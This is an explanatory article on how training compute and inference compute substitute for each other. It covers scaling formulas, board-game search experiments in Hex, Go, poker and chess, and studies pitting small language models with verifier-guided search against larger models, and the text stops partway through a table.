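# The trade-off between training compute and inference compute

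## What is being traded, and how it is counted

Developers can improve an artificial intelligence system by using more computation to train it (training compute), and operators can improve it by using more each time they run it (inference compute). Within limits, one can replace the other. A small model that works through a problem at length, or attempts it many times, can match a larger model that answers at once. How much of one it takes to replace the other matters to any company that has to divide a fixed stock of chips between building models and serving them. It also affects how much capability someone can get out of an existing model.

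For most of the past decade, better systems came mainly from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that since January 2025 more of the improvement has come from refinements after the main training run and from extra computation at the time of use.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

Most of the evidence concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are fragments about the size of a short word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This takes weeks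 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of worked examples, or with rewards for good answers. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed.

Training and inference compute are both usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the two approximations on which most of the field relies. To process one token, the network multiplies each parameter by an intermediate value and adds the product to a running sum. These are two operations per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small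 change in each parameter would have changed the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, because at every layer it computes one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOPs per token, three times as many as inference, and about 6ND FLOPs for D tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The approximations give 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs for training and 350 billion FLOPs per token for inference.

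Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared 6ND with an itemised count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. The 2N estimate is less accurate for long text because it leaves out the work a transformer, the standard design for language models, does to compare each token with earlier ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) therefore treats 2N as the limiting case for large models and short contexts. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the omitted work equals the rest once the context is twelve times as long as the network is wide. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192, that is about 98,000 tokens. Systems that reason at great length can reach this point, where 2N counts only half the compute they use per token. FLOPs also leave out the time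 that chips spend moving data, which is why Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (2026) compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed.

Sources define "training compute" differently. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* restricts the term to the final training run, but notes that GPT-5 probably took more compute than its predecessor if the experiments behind it are counted. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the model runs that generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards, although those runs are technically inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates inference during training from inference in deployment, and only the second belongs on the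 inference side of the trade. All computation that goes into producing a model is training compute, and the 6ND formula covers the pretraining part of it.

### What a training budget buys

Researchers usually measure the result of pretraining by the loss, which is the average surprise of the model at the token that really comes next. Lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues, working at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their final losses:

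L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which isn't zero because nobody can foresee every next word. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is for learning from only D tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data penalty by about 18%. Adding parameters can make up for a shortage of text only up to a point, and vice versa.

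There is a best way to split a fixed training budget between parameters and tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways and concluded that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, which later became the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher, and used a quarter as much compute per token. Gopher had used its training budget poorly, so Chinchilla could improve on it without giving anything up. Training compute trades off against inference compute only once such waste is removed.

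The individual constants are less certain than the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the original data and got different values, but still a ratio near 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and found a ratio of about 20 under each.

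### One query and a lifetime of queries

"Inference compute" can mean the compute used for one token, for one query, or for everything a model does over its lifetime. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) write total training and inference compute as 6N·D_train + 2N·D_inference, where N is the number of parameters, D_train is the number of pretraining tokens, and D_inference is the number of input and output tokens across all requests. The inference load, R, is D_inference divided by D_train. Training and inference use equal compute when R = 3, whatever the size of the model.

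A service with 300 million users who each send one query a day, at 1,000 tokens per query, processes about 110 trillion tokens a year. If its model is the size of GPT-3 and is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training uses 3.5 trillion tokens. Each training token takes as much compute as three tokens in use, so training takes as much compute as serving 10.5 trillion tokens, or about a tenth of the year's use. The service's total compute passes that of training after 35 days.

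The result depends somewhat on how many training tokens count as "compute-optimal", but in every case a year's use takes more compute than training. For 175 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues give 3.7 trillion tokens in one place and more than 4.2 trillion in another, a difference that hardly changes the result. Their fitted loss formula gives 12 trillion, and training would then take about a third as much compute as a year's use.

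Real volumes have been closer to parity. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. With training sets on the order of 10 trillion tokens, that gives an R of 3.6. The comparison is rough because it treats all of OpenAI's traffic as if one model served it.

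A single query in the 300-million-user example takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, about one ten-billionth of the training compute. Someone with one important problem could sample a hundred answers and still use only a hundred-millionth of the training compute. If the operator sampled a hundred answers for each query from every user, a year of service would take about a thousand times as much compute as training. So a technique can be practical for a researcher with one theorem to prove and impractical for a chatbot, even though it uses the same compute per query.

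### Ways of moving compute

The simplest way to reduce both training and inference compute is to shrink the model, because N appears in both formulas. Shrinking also makes the model worse, and making up the difference takes extra compute, either for training before release or for inference afterward.

Overtraining a smaller model means training it on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. It makes up for the model's smaller size before release, and each token the model later serves takes less compute than a larger model would need. The extra training isn't wasteful because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the rule minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and the more tokens a model will serve, the smaller the model worth training.

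A model can make up for less training compute by reasoning longer during use. It writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, and each extra token adds another 2N to inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such systems also take extra training to learn to reason well, so longer reasoning adds to training compute too.

In repeated sampling, the operator draws several independent answers to a question and selects among them. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over its problems. Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because problems differ in difficulty. If every problem has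 a 5% chance of success per attempt, a hundred attempts will solve about 99% of them. If half the problems have a 10% chance and the other half have none, the average for a single attempt is still 5%, but a hundred attempts will solve only about 50%. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that working from average accuracy alone overestimates pass@k for this reason, and they model the spread of difficulty explicitly.

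Drawing k samples from a model with N parameters is counted as 2Nk FLOPs for each token served. With 140 billion FLOPs per token, a 70-billion-parameter model gets one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten. But pass@k measures only whether at least one of the k samples is correct. Picking out a correct answer takes a verifier, which is a program or model that can recognize one, and the practical gain from extra samples can be much smaller where checking is difficult.

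Tree search suits problems that unfold in steps, especially board games. The program explores possible continuations from the current position, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and searches the promising ones more. The operator can make the program play better by letting it explore more continuations before each move.

### The exchange rate and the shape of the curve

Both kinds of compute range over many factors of ten, so researchers compare them in orders of magnitude. The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. At a rate of 1, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs ten times the inference compute, and at a rate of 2 it needs a hundred times. Epoch AI uses 1 as a working simplification, and experiments on the board game Hex gave about 1.2. When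 the rate is high, inference is a poor substitute for training, and a little extra training saves a lot of inference.

An equal-performance curve joins all the combinations of training compute and inference compute that perform equally well, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical, both on logarithmic scales. The curve's steepness at any point is the exchange rate there, and it changes along the curve. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the useful range, or span, is often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond it in both directions. The curve looks like an L with a rounded corner, nearly vertical where training compute is scarce and nearly flat where it is plentiful.

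The loss formula explains the flat arm. With the published constants, the model that reaches Chinchilla's loss with the least training compute has about 30 billion parameters and is trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. (That is far more text per parameter than the 20-to-1 rule gives, a known oddity of these constants.) A model a quarter of that size can reach the same loss with about 2.9 times the training compute, an exchange rate of 1.3. Halving the model again multiplies the training compute by another 35, and the rate for that step drops to 0.2. A model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters can't reach this loss with any amount of text, because the size penalty alone puts its loss above the target. Other constants would change these figures, but any version of the formula has such a minimum model size.

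On the vertical arm, training compute is so low that extra inference compute can't make up for it. In repeated sampling, for example, if less training lowers each sample's chance of success from 10% to 1%, taking about ten times as many samples restores the old result, but no number of samples is enough if that chance falls to zero.

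## Board-game experiments on training and search

Some of the clearest measurements of the trade-off come from board games. A computer can play millions of games in a few hours, and the rules determine the winner. On small boards, researchers can also compute perfect play, so they know how much a program could still improve. Most of the experiments use the family of programs that began with AlphaGo Zero.

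### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaGo Zero is a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by studying thousands of human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from random play (Google DeepMind, 2017). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a general version of the program that extends the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

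*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method in detail, which combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search then runs a series of simulations, each of which starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is the average evaluation of the positions found so far beyond that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.6 and eleven visits gets a bonus of 0.05 on this scale, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.1. The search therefore tries the second move unless the first has led to clearly better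 positions.

When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once and the program updates the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program chooses its move based on how often the search visited each option. Moves chosen this way are usually much stronger than the network's first guesses.

The program learns by playing against itself, searching before every move. It then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts and its evaluations closer to the game results. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and those searches give the network better moves to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move.

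Search during self-play counts as training compute and makes up nearly all of it. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) put the ratio in their AlphaZero runs at about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass. After training, researchers can set the size of the search anywhere from a single evaluation to many thousands, so they can test one network at many levels of inference compute without retraining it.

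### Training compute and strength in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the trade-off between training and search in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest size on which the existing program MoHex can play perfectly. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons.

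Jones saved copies of the networks at intervals during training, producing 2,800 snapshots trained with different amounts of compute. The snapshots played each other 1,024 times per pairing, for about 700 million matches in all. The whole project took around 600 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

Jones measured strength in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Elo determines only the differences between players' ratings, so Jones set the rating for MoHex's perfect play at zero. The best trained agents played about evenly with MoHex.

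For each amount of training compute, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot reached. On every board size, this best rating rose by about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute between random play and perfect play. On the 9×9 board, random and perfect play are about 2,000 Elo apart, so going from one to the other takes roughly a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Perfect play needed seven times as much compute with each one-step increase in board size.

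Elo can mislead when wins form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. As a check, Jones rated every agent only by its results against one top agent. The data were noisier, and the slope was 600.

Jones also describes the slope as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the time. (A slope of 500 gives 70%.) Twice the compute also wins two-thirds of the time in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. If Hex worked like that, extra training would amount to drawing more strategies and keeping the best, but Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

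### Fifteenfold search for tenfold training

All those matches used a search tree of 64 nodes, the same size as in training. Each node is one position for the network to evaluate. Jones then had snapshots trained on the 9×9 board play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes, an experiment that Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on language-model scaling, had suggested. A snapshot's rating rose along an S-shaped curve as its tree grew.

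Jones then worked out which combinations of training and search reached the same rating. On logarithmic axes, these combinations lay close to a straight line. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the inference compute needed per move by a factor of about 15. Inference compute therefore fell roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power 1.18, the base-10 logarithm of 15. At that rate, cutting search 512-fold takes about 200 times as much training.

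The line ends at a tree of one node, because a program has to evaluate at least one position to choose a move. Once a network reaches the target rating with a single node, further training can make the program stronger but can't reduce the search any further. The other limit is perfect play. The S-shaped curves flatten near zero Elo, where neither more training nor more search improves the program.

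The rate can be used to calculate how many moves a network must play before extra training reduces its total compute. Jones found that a network with 500,000 parameters, using about 500,000 FLOPs per evaluation, was enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board. Suppose one copy of this network is trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs and searches 34 nodes per move, while another is trained with a tenth as much compute and needs 512 nodes per move to play equally well. The second copy saves 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs in training but uses about 240 million more on each move. Its total compute is lower for the first 38 million moves, or more than 900,000 games.

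Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, since search has to find a good move for only one position while training has to prepare the network for all of them. The result went against that expectation, but it covers only one game on one board size, and the paper gives no margin of error for the factor of fifteen. In the introduction, Jones says only that extra training compute reduces test-time compute "by a similar factor".

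Hex is also an unusually favourable setting for search. A program can use the rules to simulate any move exactly and determine who won at the end of a game. No comparable simulator exists for drafting a contract or choosing a medical treatment, where the consequences of a step are uncertain and people may disagree about whether the outcome was good. Such tasks also have no known best score, so nobody can tell how close a system is to the best possible performance.

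Games also differ from some other tasks in that more search can, in principle, make up for a lack of training. The rules of Hex determine perfect play, so an untrained program could find it by searching every continuation. In other tasks, a lack of training can put the right answer out of reach of any amount of search. For example, a language model that never learned the date of a treaty can't work it out by thinking longer.

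### Connect Four and Pentago

The slope of 500 Elo doesn't hold for every game. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move and try to line up five pieces. They rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents, and repeated each training run six times from different random starting points.

In both games, playing strength rose in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55. That comes to 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain the gap, but they suggest it may come from differences between the games, or from Jones making networks deeper as well as wider while they changed only the width. As in Hex, ratings climbed steadily until the agents approached perfect play and then levelled off.

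Neumann and Gros fixed the search at 300 steps per move in their main experiments, so those results don't give an exchange rate between training and inference compute. In a further Connect Four experiment, they gave fully trained agents the same inference compute per move, so a network that needed ten times as much compute to evaluate got a tenth of the search steps. Up to a certain size, larger networks won, even though the smallest ones had up to a hundred times as many steps. Beyond that size, too little compute was left for search and the trend broke down. With more compute per move, the trend continued to larger network sizes. Training compute was plentiful for all these agents, so the experiment shows how best to divide inference compute between network size and search when training is not a constraint.

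Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size for a given training budget grows as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63. Applied to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, this formula implies that DeepMind's networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. This is a large extrapolation, from simple networks on small boards to much larger networks on Go and chess. Neumann and Gros note that a small network has an advantage in play because it can examine more positions within a time limit. If they're right about the sizes, AlphaGo Zero was an example of overtraining.

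Larger networks don't always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) adds Oware and checkers, again with 300 search steps in both training and play. It links cases where larger networks play no better to games in which end-game positions are among the most common in the data. In those games, larger networks got better at end-game positions but worse at early positions that matter more to the result.

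### Go without search

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185 Elo. When the same network just played its most probable move, it reached 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, used this gap of around 2,000 Elo points to estimate how much training the search replaced. In *Strategic Games*, a recorded lecture for Stanford's CS25 course, he applied a rule of thumb that doubling either the search or the model and its training adds about 120 Elo. Closing the gap without search would take nearly 17 doublings, so the network and its training would have to be about 100,000 times as large.

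This estimate depends heavily on the slope. At Jones's 500 Elo per tenfold increase, the same 2,000 points correspond to a factor of 10,000, and at the 220 Elo that Neumann and Gros measured, to a factor of more than a billion. Both slopes come from games other than Go and from agents that used search when they were rated. The tournament shows that search was worth about 2,130 points to this network, but not how much training would have replaced it.

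### The poker claim

Brown's better-known claim is about poker. In a TED talk (transcript on VoiceTube), Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds during a hand improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The idea came from a 2015 match that Brown's team lost to four leading professionals. The team's program had played almost a trillion hands in training but took about 10 milliseconds over each decision, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes.

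*RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of slides for another Stanford course, traces the result to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). The game is two-player ("heads-up") no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to solve directly. Programs therefore group similar situations into buckets and compute one strategy for each bucket in advance. More buckets give a finer strategy and a larger model. With search, the program also works out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand during play.

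Brown and Sandholm tested this on smaller versions of the game. They measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to its most damaging opponent than an optimal strategy would. The unit is a thousandth of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The results below use the search method that did best with 200 buckets.

| Game | No search, 200 buckets | No search, most buckets tested | Search, 200 buckets |
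|---|---|---|---|
| Flop hold'em, few bet options | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |
| Flop hold'em, more bet options | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000 buckets) | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000 buckets) | 113.3 |

In Brown and Sandholm's measurements on the two flop games, search with 200 buckets did nearly as well as 30,000 buckets without search. Adding search therefore helped almost as much as making the model 150 times larger.

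The factor of 100,000 fits only the turn game. In that game, using a hundred times as many buckets cut exploitability by about half, while search cut it by a factor of six. No strategy without search came close to that. Brown explained in the Stanford lecture that the 100,000 figure comes from extending the no-search line until it reaches the level of search. Using the numbers in the table, a straight line on logarithmic axes reaches that level with about 180,000 times as many buckets.

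The line can't stay straight that far. The turn game has about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, and multiplying 200 buckets by 180,000 gives 36 million. With one bucket for every situation, the grouping loses nothing and a full solution would have zero exploitability, so the true curve must fall faster as it approaches that point. The limit is much closer for the 20,000-bucket strategy, which search improved from 345.5 to 70.7, because a model only about 2,800 times larger would have a bucket for every situation.

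The comparison also doesn't show how much training compute a given amount of search compute can replace. Brown and Sandholm counted buckets rather than operations, and they compared play with and without search but did not vary the length of the search. The comparison leaves out the longer training that Brown mentions in his TED talk. In that talk, Brown rounds Jones's result, treating a tenfold increase in training compute as equivalent to a tenfold increase in search compute.

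Search still made a large practical difference. The team's next program, Libratus, used it to beat four professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. A later six-player program, Pluribus, cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores, according to Brown's lecture.

Poker also shows that extra inference compute can make play worse. A player can't see the opponent's cards, so the best play in one part of the game depends on what would have happened in parts the hand never reached. A simple search that ignored this often did well, but in the flop game with more bet options and 30,000 buckets, it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8.

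### Chess without search

Other researchers have tried to train models to play without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16, a leading engine that relies on search, score every legal move in positions from 10 million human chess games. They trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to predict these scores. In play, the model scores each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the best without looking further ahead.

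In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the largest model reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level on that site's scale. Its rating against other programs was 2,299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

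The total compute still included search, because Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion moves to produce the training data, or about 8,864 days on a single processor. The model was still weaker than Stockfish, which scored 2,711 in the same tournament at the setting used for the data. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling the size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the gap.

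The paper also compares AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. AlphaZero was rated 1,777 when it played its network's first choice of move and 2,470 when it ran 400 simulations per move. Search raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, from 2,292 to 2,858.

A comparison of Leela and AlphaZero shows training replacing search. When Leela only evaluated the position after each legal move, its rating was 2,418, close to AlphaZero's with 400 simulations, and it used about a thirteenth as many evaluations. The comparison doesn't show how much training compute replaces a given amount of search, because the networks differ in design and Leela's training compute was not public.

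The benefit of search depends on how well the network judges positions. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), adding 100 simulations to a weak chess network raised its rating from 1,075 to 1,186, while another network gained only two points, from 1,467 to 1,469. A model trained to predict later moves as well as the next one was rated 653 points above the first network without search and 542 points above it with search. This model has no separate tree search because it looks ahead inside the network.

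The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These ratings come from a list of computer opponents, and their scale isn't comparable with Lichess's.

The best network for playing without search is now Leela's Chessformer, a transformer that the project describes in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). Some researchers call it grandmaster-level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network, using a single forward pass per move, won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence doesn't justify the label. They point out that nobody has tested these networks in slow games, and that online ratings are much higher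 than ratings from in-person tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues also tried to improve Chessformer with more training. The network had learned to copy the results of searches, so they had it play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning. After about 2,000 training steps, it solved 94.9% of a set of chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength barely changed. Another version, trained only on puzzles, improved the most on tactics but lost about 260 Elo in actual games. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor measure of how much search a network can go without.

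A little search may be so useful because the original network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. A search of only the top two moves would have included the correct move in those cases, though it would still have needed an accurate enough evaluation to select it.

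## Experiments pitting small language models with search against larger ones

Unlike a Hex program, a language model solving a mathematics problem has no game rules for checking its progress, so researchers who want it to search have to supply a verifier, usually a second model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, ran the first systematic test of how far such search can replace a larger language model when the comparison also counts training compute. The paper came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length. The model it tested is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later experiments still use its method of comparison.

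### Revision and guided search

The small model was PaLM 2-S*, from a family that Google released in 2023. It answered 500 test questions from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra inference compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and the hard part is reasoning from it.

Snell and colleagues tried two ways of using the extra compute, one of which was revision. They trained a copy of the model on short sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it would learn to correct earlier attempts. The trained model then wrote one answer after another, each time with its latest four attempts in its context. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose from the whole chain instead of taking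 the last answer.

The other way was search guided by a process reward model, a verifier that estimates after each step how likely a solution is to end correctly. The researchers trained it by having the small model finish solutions many times from each intermediate step and recording how often the result was right. The verifier could then guide several kinds of search. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete solutions, and the verifier's scores are used to choose among the final answers. Beam search uses the scores after each step. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the model writes 16 versions of the first step, the search keeps the four with the highest scores, the model writes four continuations of each, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

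Snell and colleagues expected the best method to depend on how hard a question was for the model. They sampled 2,048 answers to each question, calculated the share that were correct, and sorted the questions by that share into five equal bins. For each bin and budget, they picked the method that did best on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

Revising answers in sequence worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Beam search beat best-of-N in the third and fourth difficulty bins. In the two easiest bins, it lowered accuracy as the budget grew, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier wrongly scored highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps. No method made much progress in the hardest bin. Choosing the method by difficulty saved up to three-quarters of the compute. With revisions, for example, 64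 samples did better than 256 independent ones.

### Matching the two budgets

Snell and colleagues compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, which gave one answer per question by always choosing the most probable next token ("greedy" decoding). To match the two in FLOPs, they calculated how much extra inference the small model could use with the compute saved by not training and running the larger one.

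The small model takes 6N·D_train FLOPs to train and 2N·D_inference to run over its lifetime, with D_inference counted here at one answer per query. A model M times as large, with the same training text and answers of the same length, needs M times as much of both. The small model can then multiply its inference by k, where

6N·D_train + k·2N·D_inference = M(6N·D_train + 2N·D_inference)

In terms of the inference load R, this gives

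k = M + 3(M − 1)/R

The first term is the compute the larger model would use on each answer, and the second is the training compute saved, spread over all the queries. For M = 14 the saving is 39/R, which is large for a lightly used model and shrinks to almost nothing as use grows. Snell and colleagues tested three loads.

| Inference load (R), at one answer per query | Small model's inference allowance (k) | Its inference compute relative to the larger model's | Exchange rate at which the two options tie |
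|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times | 0.57 |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times | 0.05 |

The last column is calculated from the third. The small model has a fourteenth of the larger model's training compute, and at the lightest load it may use 18 times as much inference compute. If it needs exactly that much to do equally well, 1.27 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace 1.15 of training compute, a rate of 1.1. The small model does better than the larger one whenever the true rate is lower than the one in the table, so the test gets harder for the small model as the load rises.

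R is the ratio of inference tokens to training tokens before any extra sampling. At R = 0.16, a small model that uses its full compute allowance processes about 41 inference tokens for every training token, and inference accounts for 93% of its lifetime compute.

### Which option won

The small model with search generally did better than the larger model in the three easiest bins, and sometimes in the fourth. The larger model usually did better in the hardest bin, and its advantage extended to easier questions as the load rose. For revisions, Snell and colleagues summarised the results in three groups of questions. The figures give the small model's accuracy relative to the larger model's, so a positive number means the small model with extra inference was more accurate.

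| Questions | R = 0.16 | R = 0.79 | R = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |

Together, the two tables give rough exchange rates. On medium questions, the two options nearly tied at R = 0.79, which puts the rate a little below 0.57. On hard questions, the tie falls between the first two loads, so the rate is between 0.57 and 1.1. Both rates are lower than the 1.2 that Jones measured in Hex, so inference was a better substitute for training here. On easy questions, the small model outperformed the larger one with hardly more inference compute, so the rate was below 0.05 and the additional size helped very little.

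Verifier-guided search followed a similar pattern. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute aren't interchangeable one for one, and that extra inference compute works best on questions already within the small model's capabilities.

### The unequal baseline

These rates probably overstate how well the small model compares with the larger one, because the larger one was tested without search. At the lightest load, the small model could make up to 258 attempts, with a verifier to choose among them, while the larger model answered once. An operator with the larger model could sample from it repeatedly too.

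If the larger model gives n answers per query, the matching rule allows the small model Mn + 3(M − 1)/R answers. With 16 answers from the larger model at R = 0.16, the small model gets 468, or 29 for each of the larger model's answers, compared with 258 when the larger model gives only one. The more the larger model samples, the less the saving in training matters, and the ratio falls toward M, which is 14 here. Whether the small model would still outperform the larger one depends on which gains more from each additional sample, which Snell and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure.

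The larger model may also have been a poor use of training compute. Snell and colleagues increased the number of parameters 14-fold but held the training data fixed, as Meta had done with its LLaMA models. If the small model began near the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, it would have been better to use 14 times the compute to multiply parameters and tokens by about 3.7 each. The resulting model would be more accurate than the 14-fold larger one for the same training compute, and would need only 3.7 times as much compute per token as the small one. At R = 22, the small model's allowance would then fall from 16 to about 5.5. At R = 0.16 it would hardly change, because most of the allowance there comes from training. The small model might also have done better with different training, since its pretraining had not prepared it for repeated sampling.

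The comparison omits some of the small model's compute. Snell and colleagues used 2,048 samples to judge the difficulty of each question, about eight times the largest sample budget in the test, but did not count them. In this part of the study, they also used the answer key to sort the questions by difficulty. Sorting by the verifier's scores instead worked about as well for choosing methods, but it needed the same 2,048 samples. They suggest training a model to predict difficulty directly, which would take much less compute. The budget counts sampled answers, so it also leaves out the compute used to run the verifier, and the formula has no term for the additional training that taught the model to revise and to verify.

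### Sampling from both models

Two other studies from the summer of 2024 let both models sample. They compare only inference compute, which is the least favorable comparison for the small model because it ignores that model's lower training compute, as if R were infinite.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared two Llemma mathematics models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The smaller one needed about half as many FLOPs to reach similar accuracy on MATH and on the easier word problems of GSM8K. However, a third model with 34 billion parameters served as the verifier for both, and the paper lists the same FLOPs for methods with and without it. The table adds the verifier's missing compute, assuming that it reads each solution once. Majority voting chooses the most common answer, while weighted voting also takes the verifier's scores into account.

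| Model and method | Samples | Published FLOPs per question | FLOPs with the verifier | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, majority vote | 32 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 41.0% |
| 34B, majority vote | 8 | 1.52 × 10¹⁴ | 1.52 × 10¹⁴ | 39.9% |
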